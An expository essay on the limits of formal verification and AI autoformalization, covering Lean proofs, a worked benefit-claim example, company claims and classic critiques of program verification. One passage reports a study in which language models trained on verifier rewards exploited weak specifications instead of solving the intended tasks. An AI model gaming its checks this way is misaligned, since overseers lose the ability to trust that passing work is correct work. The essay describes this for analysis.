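# Whether verifiable reasoning can extend beyond mathematics

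## What a proof checker checks, and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving that a program, a proof or an argument meets a formal specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what counts as correct. The proof is written in a logic whose every step a computer can check. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack this way (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). The method has mostly stayed a specialty because the proofs are hard and slow to write. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, which raises the question of whether the same kind of checking could cover a legal judgment, a scientific claim or the case for a policy. Extending it to these areas requires a translation from ordinary language into a formal one (called autoformalization when an AI system does it). It also requires a clear idea of what a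 successful check establishes, which is less than the word "proof" suggests.

### Formal languages and rules of inference

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and an exact grammar. Its formal semantics is a set of rules that determine what each expression refers to and, from that, when a sentence is true. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, builds his definition of a logic around logical consequence. A sentence is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every possible situation where they are all true.

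Nobody can check every possible situation, since there are usually infinitely many. Logicians therefore use inference rules, each of which permits a step from sentences of certain shapes to another sentence. The best known, modus ponens, permits the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", whatever p and q are. A derivation, or formal proof, is a finite series of such steps from premises to a conclusion. A theorem about the rules of classical logic, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, establishes that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

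Because the rules mention only the shape of sentences, a program can check a derivation mechanically by comparing each line with the earlier lines and a short list of permitted moves. It doesn't need to understand the subject or have any information about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, following the logician Alfred Tarski, makes it a defining feature of logical consequence that one can determine whether it holds "without appeal to sense-experience".

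Finding a derivation is much harder than checking one, just as solving a sudoku is harder than checking a completed grid. *Propositions as Types* recounts how Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is true or false. Writing proofs has also been laborious in practice. The operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. A computer can recheck the proof of its correctness unattended, but by Kleppmann's account writing that proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

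### Proof assistants, kernels and the link between proofs and programs

A proof assistant is software that lets people write statements and proofs as code and checks every step. According to Farmer, the first was Automath, which grew out of a project Nicolaas de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. Its successors include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. The examples below come from Lean.

Proof assistants such as Lean are elaborate programs, and their search procedures and convenience features may have bugs. These bugs do limited harm because every finished proof must pass through a small component, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each inference. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean to verify part of a blockchain system, points out that the kernel will reject an invalid proof produced by faulty automation. The kernel will also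 reject an invalid proof written by an unreliable author. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which covers both mathematics and hardware, no human reviews any proof, and trust rests on the kernel and the statement being proved rather than on the AI model that produced the proof.

Lean's kernel does its work through a surprising match between proofs and programs. Programmers sort values into types: 7 is a whole number, "seven" is a piece of text, and a function of type A → B takes a value of type A and returns one of type B. In 1934 the logician Haskell Curry noticed that this arrow behaves just like "if ... then". In 1969 William Howard extended the match to "and", "or" and "for every". Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. To prove "if p then q" is to write a function that turns any proof of p into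 a proof of q. Here is modus ponens in Lean:

```
theorem modus_ponens (p q : Prop) : (p → q) → p → q :=
  fun f h => f h
```

The text before the `:=` states the claim that for any propositions p and q, if p implies q and p holds, then q holds. The proof comes after it and is a function with two inputs. The input `f` is a proof of "if p then q", so it is itself a function. The input `h` is a proof of p. Applying `f` to `h`, written `f h`, gives a proof of q. If the proof had `h` in place of `f h`, Lean would reject the theorem, because `h` proves p and the claim requires a proof of q. The *Propositions and Proofs* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that to prove an assertion p, one writes a term of type p, and Lean checks that the term has that type.

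People wrote the kernel, so it can contain mistakes. The worst kind, a soundness bug, would let someone prove False, from which any statement follows, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes. Independent checkers guard against this. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. The kernel also rejects some correct proofs, because type checking in Lean is undecidable in theory. In a discussion on Lean's public chat (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2019), van Doorn called such cases incredibly rare and said he had never met one.

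Even if the kernel is perfect, a reader must trust other things too. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, an algebra proof from October 2026, lists them in full. They include the compiler and interpreter behind 25 checking programs that ran outside the kernel, two cited results that the proof assumes as axioms, and the formal statement of the main theorem, with the four short definitions it uses. Whether to trust the compiler and interpreter is an engineering question. The axioms and the formal statement raise different questions, which an example from outside mathematics shows more clearly.

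### A benefit claim, worked through

Suppose a town pays a benefit to any resident who earns under 1,000 a month. Ana is a resident and earns 900, so the benefit is due to her. First-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about individuals and their properties, can express this argument. Resident(x) means "x is a resident", income(x) is x's monthly earnings, and Due(x) means "the benefit is due to x". The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and".

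1. ∀x ((Resident(x) ∧ income(x) < 1000) → Due(x)). Premise: the rule.
2. Resident(ana). Premise.
3. income(ana) = 900. Premise.
4. income(ana) < 1000. From line 3, by arithmetic.
5. Resident(ana) ∧ income(ana) < 1000. From lines 2 and 4, by joining them.
6. (Resident(ana) ∧ income(ana) < 1000) → Due(ana). From line 1, since what holds for everyone holds for Ana.
7. Due(ana). From lines 5 and 6, by modus ponens.

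In Lean the same argument looks like this:

```
theorem ana_is_due {Person : Type} (Resident Due : Person → Prop)
    (income : Person → Nat) (ana : Person)
    (rule : ∀ x, Resident x ∧ income x < 1000 → Due x)
    (h1 : Resident ana) (h2 : income ana = 900) : Due ana :=
  rule ana ⟨h1, by omega⟩
```

The last line is the proof. It applies the rule to Ana and to a pair of facts. The first is that she is a resident (`h1`). The second is that her income is below 1,000, which `omega`, one of Lean's automatic procedures for arithmetic, derives from `h2`.

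Someone who doubts that the town owes Ana money could be doubting that line 7 follows from lines 1 to 3. The kernel verifies that it does. If 900 were changed to 1,100, the proof would fail.

Someone could also doubt whether the formula means what the town's rule means. A resident might be anyone with a registered address, or only someone who has lived in the town for six months. "Earns" might refer to pay before or after tax, in the current month or averaged over a year. The Lean version stores income as a whole number (`Nat`), so somebody has to decide how to treat an income of 999.60. Line 1 also gives only a sufficient condition, so nobody can derive from it that a resident earning 1,200 is *not* owed the benefit, although most people who read the rule would assume this.

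Finally, the doubt could be about a premise, such as whether Ana earns 900. Logic can't help with that, so one would need evidence such as a payslip or confirmation from her employer.

The kernel checks only the derivation. In the Lean code, `Resident` and `Due` are variables, so the theorem holds for any two properties. The same proof would pass if `Resident` meant "owns a car" and `Due` meant "must pay road tax". Ana's income is also a hypothesis. If she actually earns 1,400, the theorem is still true but useless for deciding her case. If a clerk enters her income as 900 in one place and 1,100 in another, and both go in as premises, every conclusion follows, including that the benefit is due and that it is not. According to its manual, Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, so it offers no general protection against this.

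The formal semantics gives every expression a meaning, but it does not ensure fidelity. It specifies only that Resident(ana) is true when Ana belongs to the set for which "Resident" stands. Whoever wrote the formula decides which set that should be. A machine could check this choice only against a second formal account of what the town meant, and the same question would then arise about that account.

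Mathematicians face this problem too. Avigad and colleagues give the example of a theorem stating that `mul x y = mul y x` for all x and y. If the library does not define `mul` as multiplication, the proof is valid but does not establish that multiplication is commutative. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In the strictest, a user writes the statement in a trusted file, builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and has the kernel replay it. Even this check assumes, among other things, that the statement contains no human error.

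### Valid, sound, verified, validated

Philosophers have long had names for part of this division. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument about toasters: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. That is valid, and a proof assistant would accept a formal version of it without complaint. It is not sound. (Logicians also call a whole proof system sound when its rules never lead from truth to falsehood, which is a fact about the rules and lends no support to anybody's premises.)

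Neither term covers fidelity, because both definitions assume that the meaning of the sentences is settled. In ordinary language it often isn't. The encyclopedia's example is an argument with the premises "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" and "Visiting dignitaries is always boring", and the conclusion that the King and Queen are doing something boring. The argument is valid if the King and Queen are paying a visit to dignitaries, and invalid if they are the dignitaries. A kernel can check either reading once somebody has written it down, but that person has already chosen the reading, which determines whether the argument is valid.

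Engineers draw a different line, between verification and validation. The usual source for the distinction is Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives it as two questions. Verification addresses the question "am I building the product right?" and validation addresses "am I building the right product?" A verified program meets its specification. Validation covers whether the specification is the one anybody wanted, which involves more than whether it states the intended rule accurately. The formula for the town's benefit might capture the council's rule exactly, and the rule might still be a poor one, since a resident whose pay rises from 990 to 1,010 loses the whole benefit.

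Specifications go wrong in ordinary ways. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, defines a sorted list of integers as one in which no entry is greater than any later entry. This is a fine definition of "sorted" but an incomplete specification for a sorting program, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

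AI systems readily find such gaps in specifications during training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. The verifier worked correctly throughout, but some of the specifications it was given were weak, and Tan found that the models were exploiting them instead of implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks, a further round of training, in which the models could respond to the verifier's feedback, raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

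### Two meanings of "verifiable"

So far "verifiable" has meant provable against a specification, but people also use the word for anything they can reliably check. Ana's wage is verifiable in this wider sense because the town can look at her payslip, though no proof assistant can derive it from first principles. Wayne describes the correctness of software as a spectrum, with formal proof at one extreme and simpler, narrower checks, such as tests, further along. A test runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can be excellent evidence, but it leaves all other inputs unexamined.

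AI research makes the two senses of "verifiable" especially easy to confuse. Developers train language models on "verifiable rewards", signals that an automatic check computes. The check may be whether a proof is accepted, whether a test is passed, or just whether the final answer matches the one on file. A matching answer to an arithmetic problem shows that the model got the right number, but it is only weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, because two errors may have cancelled out. Someone who hears that a model does well on "verifiable" problems may therefore assume that a machine checked its reasoning when it only compared the final answers with an answer key.

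Chemists can check a result by repeating the experiment, without anyone having put the standards of good chemistry into logic. Similarly, the lack of a formal specification for good legal advice does not show that all legal advice is equally hard to check.

People who disagree about a mathematical proof can usually agree on the definitions and axioms, so any error is most likely to be in the derivation, where a kernel is very good at finding it. Lawyers, scientists, officials and people making everyday decisions often dispute the premises, and nobody has formally defined what a correct answer to their questions would be. Can verifiable reasoning, in either sense of the word, extend to those questions?

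## The case for extending formal verification to all reasoning

People hoped to verify all reasoning formally long before there were computers. In the 1670s and 1680s Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and co-inventor of calculus, planned a universal language with a symbol for every simple concept, a way to combine these into complex concepts, and rules for calculating with them. Two people who disagreed could write out their positions and say "let us calculate", and the result would show who was right.

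In 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as symbols for concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which he defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. The sentence "every human is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, which anyone can check by dividing. He thought a few able people could finish this symbolic language in about five years, and he expected it to settle questions of morality and metaphysics too.

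Leibniz never finished his formal language for reasoning. Logicians have since built formal languages and rules of inference, and proof assistants do the calculating, but somebody still has to translate ordinary claims into symbols. The arithmetic in Leibniz's example is trivial, but the result is correct only if "rational animal" is the right definition of "human". The current case for extending verification rests on the idea that AI systems can do the translating.

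### Szegedy's plan for autoformalization

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, gave the idea its modern form in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that a system that learned to turn mathematical writing into machine-checkable code could learn to reason in "all domains of mathematics and computer science". Szegedy estimated that people had by then formalized far less than 0.001% of mathematics (quoted in Hartnett, *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*).

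In a July 2019 draft, Szegedy defines mathematics broadly, as anything that people can specify precisely. Under this definition, checking a program or deriving the consequences of a physical model is mathematical reasoning, provided the premises are fully formalized. Szegedy concludes that a system that could learn any area of mathematics could also learn to reason about anything formal.

Szegedy then argues that such a system should read ordinary language. A prover that worked only with formal statements would have too few of them to train on. It might develop concepts that no human could interpret, and people would have to formalize each new field by hand before the prover could work on it. The mathematical literature could supply more training material, but nearly all of it is in natural language.

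In the obvious design, a translator writes several formal versions of each statement, a prover tries to prove or refute them, and successful translations become training data. Szegedy lists four ways this could fail. The first translator might be too weak to get the process started. It might produce many false statements, which the prover can never prove. It might work in one field but never in another. Or a lax filter might let mistranslations into the training data, so that every round makes the translator worse. He thought direct translation was unlikely to work in practice, because mathematical texts rely on definitions in other books and often use one word in several senses.

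His alternative relies on embeddings. A neural network can convert a statement into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, with similar statements getting nearby coordinates. The training loop then has four steps:

1. A translation model looks at an image of a page and predicts the coordinates that the correct formal version of its statement would have.
2. An exploration model starts from theorems that the system has already proved and derives new ones, earning a reward for getting close to the predicted coordinates.
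3. When a new theorem lands close enough to a target and isn't trivial, the system treats it as the formal version of the statement on the page.
4. The translation model trains on these matched pairs, and the loop starts again with better targets.

A derivation that misses its target is still useful, because the exploration model can train on it as if the conclusion it reached had been the target.

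Every theorem the loop produces is true, since the proof assistant has checked it, but that check doesn't establish that the theorem means the same thing as the source text. Szegedy argues that if the translation model is reasonably good, a true and non-trivial theorem near the target is probably the right one. That is sensible in mathematics, where most published statements are provable and a careless mistranslation is usually false. It would be little help with "the tenant gave reasonable notice", because no translation would make that provable from axioms alone.

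Szegedy expected the approach to reach software soon after mathematics. A system could take a plain description of a task and produce the specification, the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The draft also predicts that machines will surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. It adds that a strong mathematical reasoner could probably cope with any of the sciences "once they are formalized precisely".

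The programme continued without much of this design. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models could translate 25.3 per cent of a set of mathematical competition problems perfectly. The team, which included Szegedy, called the result surprising. Direct translation, which he had doubted, now worked some of the time. By 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) summarizes a more limited forecast, that verifiable data could train models to surpass human scientists in specialized domains.

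### Math, Inc., Axiom and Harmonic

Several companies now build systems of this kind and claim more for them than the 2020 paper did. Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn* includes the heading "Solve math, solve everything". The company argues that people can rely on a verified proof without knowing its details, so large numbers of people and AI agents can each work on a part, much as factories divide labour. It also argues that each verified proof serves as a reward signal for training, so the library and the agents improve together. Math, Inc. applies this argument to any problem that someone can specify unambiguously and verify by logic, including protein folding and chip design.

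Math, Inc. also promises systems that achieve verification and validation "in a demonstrable and guaranteed manner". A proof checker can guarantee only the verification, and the company doesn't explain what would guarantee the validation.

Axiom Math's *Axiom is building the verified discovery engine* claims that every complex system people want to understand "ultimately reduces to mathematical structures", citing protein folding, quantum field theory and economic models. If so, a machine that could explore mathematics on its own would be a general tool for understanding reality. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, put the case more briefly in the remark about artificial general intelligence that gives Konrad (2026) its title, *'Math Is AGI'*. In Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, the notes to a podcast interview, she says of the view that general intelligence requires formally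 verified output, "We do not believe there is any other possible future."

Harmonic's founders, Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, base their case on what an explanation requires. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Achim says that "mathematics is reasoning". Someone who solves a physics problem, does their taxes or thinks about the origin of the universe needs an explanation that, like a proof, is consistent, follows from other facts and can be checked by other people. He also argues that mathematics that looks useless at first can find uses later. Nineteenth-century geometry gave Einstein the tools for relativity, and number theory became the basis of secure digital commerce.

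All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims. Investors valued Axiom at $1.6 billion in March 2026, although Sacra, which researches private companies, had reported earlier that year that Axiom had no revenue. The companies' forecasts are partly a pitch to investors and future customers, which is a reason to assess the argument separately from the people making it.

### The argument in numbered steps

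No single source lays out the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. A proof checker gives an exact verdict on every attempted proof, so AI systems can train on its verdicts without human graders.
2. Once a checker has accepted a result, anyone can use it without rereading the proof.
3. AI translation removes most of the cost of putting informal work into formal language.
4. Every well-posed problem can be specified in a formal language.
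5. Questions in other domains reduce to mathematical questions.
6. Therefore machine-checked reasoning can extend to every domain, at least wherever people can pose their questions well.

The first three premises are about technology, and there is now a good deal of evidence for them within mathematics. There is much less evidence for the last two, which are about the world outside mathematics.

### Exact training signals

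Systems that use proof checkers have done very well in mathematics. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Axiom's system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, an undergraduate contest whose median score is typically 0 or 1 out of 120. Latent Space notes that the system solved only 8 within the time limit. Hong also reports that it solved 187 of 189 problems on Verina, a benchmark that asks for programs and proofs that they are correct.

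A checker's verdict is exact only relative to a specification, and Tan found that models exploited weak specifications to earn rewards. Checkers also have occasional bugs. In the summer of 2026, one in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

Models can also get good at mathematics without an exact signal. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a similar standard at the same olympiad by having models write out longer chains of informal reasoning. This is some evidence against Hong's view that verified output is the only route.

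### Results that people can use without reading the proof

The strongest support for this premise came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. He describes himself as "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" the mathematics around it in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

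A day later the maintainers and users of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria: the formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the theorem proved had to be exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had to accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

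Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check of *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and reports no errors. He is also writing a guide for human readers. The guide's 22 November version is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Consistent with the premise, mathematicians could thus rely on the theorem while an explanation of why it is true was still unfinished.

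People still had to judge the first criterion. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib. That was manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means.

Others can build on checked results quickly. Axiom Math says that in October 2026 it proved a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis for a large family of functions, and that the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the result the next day in work on prime numbers. Checking can also expose old mistakes. While formalizing a published proof in group theory, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. The theorem still stands because other proofs of it remain valid.

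Anyone who reuses a result also relies on its assumptions. Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom extended his method to two more classes of number systems in about 1.33 million lines of code. Inc. Russia reports that this work takes three published theorems as axioms and that nobody had yet reviewed it independently. Anyone who builds on the work therefore relies on those theorems and on Axiom's translation of them.

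### The falling cost of formalization

Writing formal proofs used to take years. Szegedy says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) announced that Math, Inc. had used its AI agent to complete a formal proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, with about 25,000 lines of Lean. Mereja reports that in September 2026 Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 13 million lines.

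Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project, announced in November 2026, is a different kind of achievement because it covers a whole body of theory. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, which experts built over years, has about 2.1 million lines, although human and AI code may need very different numbers of lines for the same content. The agents worked in parallel within a loose structure and found many of their own tasks.

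If the result holds up, it shows that AI systems can formalize a large theory in which each part depends on earlier ones. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics, so the work would give researchers in that field a base they lacked. So far the claim is the company's own, and Mehta reports no outside check.

Such a check would be harder than the one on the Riemann Hypothesis, where experts had to be sure of a single statement. A formal library contains many definitions, and a mistake in one can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it. SLMath's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, which describes a research programme planned for 2027, says that the correctness of definitions "must be checked by human experts". AI has made formal proofs far easier to write, but it has done less to make definitions easier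 to check.

The Stacks Project is also unusually easy to formalize in one respect, because its contributors had already defined their terms and written out their proofs as exactly as they could. A tenancy law or a set of medical guidelines has few exact definitions and no proofs. The formalization is strong evidence of the scale that AI translation can reach, but little evidence of how well the same agents would handle such a document.

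### Well-posed problems and the limits of specification

Latent Space quotes Hong stating the fourth premise, that "anything that can be specified can be proven". She immediately admits that people are poor at specifying everything they want, which is the premise's main weakness.

Taken literally, the quoted claim is too strong. A precisely specified claim may be false, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Hong probably means that a good enough prover can usually complete a task once it has a specification, which is reasonable to expect for much of software.

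Her concession about people is serious. If "well-posed" just means "stated without ambiguity", every well-posed problem can be specified, more or less by definition, but the argument covers only problems that somebody has managed to state that way. A council that wants a "fair" housing policy has not yet stated its problem unambiguously, and a better prover wouldn't do it for them. It is an open question how many problems in law, medicine or politics people could state precisely without losing what they care about, and success at proving theorems doesn't answer it.

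### Do other domains reduce to mathematics?

The fifth premise is true if it means only that mathematics can describe many systems, including proteins and markets. But the argument also requires that proof can settle the questions people ask about those systems, and that doesn't follow. An economist can prove that a minimum wage lowers employment in a particular model, but needs data to find out whether employers in a real city behave as the model assumes, and so whether the result applies there.

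Some of the companies' own statements suggest the same conclusion. Axiom Math says only that "the hope is" that an AI system trained on mathematics will have learned rules that reality also follows. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Achim imagines a future in which every physical phenomenon has several coherent explanations that only increasingly exotic experiments could tell apart. In that future, machines could easily produce consistent theories, but scientists would still need experiments to choose between them.

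The programme's host, Nathan Labenz, tried a cruder test. He asked Aristotle to prove "All is Love" and a factual claim about a famous death, and took its responses as a sign that some claims are too factual or too philosophical for the system. Achim's point that good explanations are consistent and open to checking still holds. Every explanation needs to be consistent, but a false one can be consistent too.

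### Three claims that need separate evidence

Companies in this field often move between three claims that could each be true without the others. The most modest is that people can formalize more domains than they have so far, and they are already doing so. Engineers use formal verification on chip designs, and Mehta mentions researchers in France who used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits, a real case similar to Ana's. Each success shows that one domain, or the most rule-bound part of it, can be formalized. To support the claim about all reasoning, companies would need successes in domains where people dispute what the rules mean.

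A more ambitious claim is that science can build on checked results. A physicist can rely on a verified theorem just as a mathematician can, and Achim's examples show how valuable that might be. But science also depends on measurements, and a proof cannot show that an instrument was working when they were taken. A verified library would therefore make only the mathematical part of science more secure.

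The boldest claim is that training on proofs makes an AI system better at reasoning in general. Swaminathan believes that working on mathematics builds "a transferable skill". Tenev, as Labenz recalls, said that getting good at mathematics helped him get good at other things. That is one person's experience, and only experiments on transfer can show whether the same holds for AI models. Even if it does, this would not extend verification to new subjects. A model that argued better about the law because it had trained on proofs would still produce legal arguments that no machine had checked.

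## The objection that verification reaches only as far as the specification

In each example so far, somebody had to decide what a formula should express before a machine could check anything. Critics of formal verification argue that, however good provers become, they can't guarantee that this decision was right. Computer scientists and philosophers developed this objection in the late 1970s and 1980s, much of it in *Communications of the ACM*. When they began, nobody had verified a working system. Some of their predictions about proofs have since turned out wrong, but their points about specifications have held up much better.

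### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. At any stage, other people may lose interest or find a mistake. Those who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. Eventually mathematicians treat the theorem as established, although for almost all theorems nobody has written out the formal derivation.

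This process is slow and fallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group gave way only when a third team produced another proof that supported the American result.

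The three argued that program verification could never earn belief in this way because nobody would read the proofs. Verifying even a small program could take dozens of pages of shallow symbol manipulation, which people would have to believe "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report success on a large real-life program, but the verified operating system kernel and C compiler have refuted that. The Riemann Hypothesis proof, which Lean's maintainers certified without reading, is a harder challenge to their argument, although the work on a guide for human readers shows that the social process continued.

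The article contains two shorter arguments that don't depend on anyone reading proofs. The first is that people describe what they want from a program in ordinary language, while the program itself is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. De Millo and colleagues thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial. The second is that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification to fit the other. After several rounds of this, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

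Some practitioners recognized the problem. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer with ten years' experience in statistical software divided the errors they had encountered into program bugs and specification errors.

### The gap between a model and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

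Smith distinguishes the program, the world and a model between them. A model is a simplified account of the world, and it has to leave things out to be useful. The model behind a system for administering drugs might include a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music. Sometimes designers leave out something important. Traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal often miss bicycles, which contain too little of it.

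Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. A correctness proof relates the program to the specification, but doesn't address how the model relates to the world. If the designers at Thule never thought of the moon, their specification wouldn't have mentioned it, and a proof would have succeeded without revealing the omission. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

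Smith illustrates this with a program that splits a number into two factors. Given C, the specification requires the program to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer adds a requirement that neither factor be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 would meet the new specification too. Smith grants that trying to prove a program correct is useful, because it forces people to be explicit about their model and often exposes mistakes like this. But only a person who knows what the program is for can recognize that 1 and 14 is a bad answer.

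The difficulty grows with everyday objects. Imagine a contract for a refrigerator that specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption, a price and a volume. A cold plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a machine that fires projectiles whenever someone opens the door. The contract could also be too strict: a customer who puts a working toaster inside a perfectly good refrigerator will find that it breaks the temperature condition. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, and Smith thinks no specification could state all of it. (Philosophers of law discuss a related difficulty, the open texture of concepts.)

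Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, makes the same point about accidents. In a magazine column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent few accidents, because most dangerous programs already meet theirs.

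The size of the gap depends on the subject. It is small in mathematics, because mathematicians study the abstract structures themselves. Smith thinks models also work fairly well for warehouse stocks or the paths of aircraft approaching an airport, where people have already defined the relevant objects and properties. They work much less well for negotiations or teaching. On this view, formal verification could extend well beyond mathematics, but it would become less valuable as the models became less adequate.

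### Fetzer on proofs and physical machines

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the more radical claim that a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". He accused verifiers of using one word for both algorithms and programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program is a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine do something, and what the machine does is a matter of fact that no deduction can settle. A proof that a program adds correctly assumes that the processor carries out its "add" instruction as the manual describes, but processors sometimes fail to do so. Smith mentions a faulty chip that put random digits into an American warning system's count of Soviet missiles and caused another false alert.

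Fetzer opposed claims like those of C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification. Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) quotes Hoare as saying that one can in principle find all the consequences of running a program from its text, "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer's argument refutes that statement if one takes it literally. But in another quotation in the bibliography, Hoare expects confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which already concedes much of Fetzer's point.

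The article angered many verification researchers. Ten of them replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that Fetzer was wrong to describe the purpose of verification as an absolute guarantee. Decades later, Ladkin (2019) gave a shorter reply in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", anything satisfies it. A one-step proof then shows that a real program on real hardware meets the specification, so verification is possible after all.

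Ladkin's proof works because its specification contains no requirements. If a specification includes any requirement about what a machine will do, the proof needs a premise about the hardware, and people have to support that premise with tests and experience. Engineers are used to this, and it is no reason to abandon verification. The part of Fetzer's argument that survives is the more general point that a derivation connects formal statements with one another, so something else has to connect them with whatever they describe, whether that is a processor, a patient or a council's housing policy.

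### The grounding regress

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply this idea to the meaning of a formal statement. They call their argument the grounding regress. It spells out the difficulty that Ana's benefit claim raised, and runs as follows:

1. Someone has an informal question, Q, and a formal statement, S, and wants a machine to check that S means what Q means.
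2. A mechanical check needs both of the things it compares to be formal.
3. So Q needs a formal version, S′.
4. The machine can compare S with S′, but now someone has to ask whether S′ means what Q means. That is the original question with a different formula in it.
5. Another formal version would raise the question again. So the series either goes on forever or ends when a person judges, without a further formal check, that some formula means what was intended.

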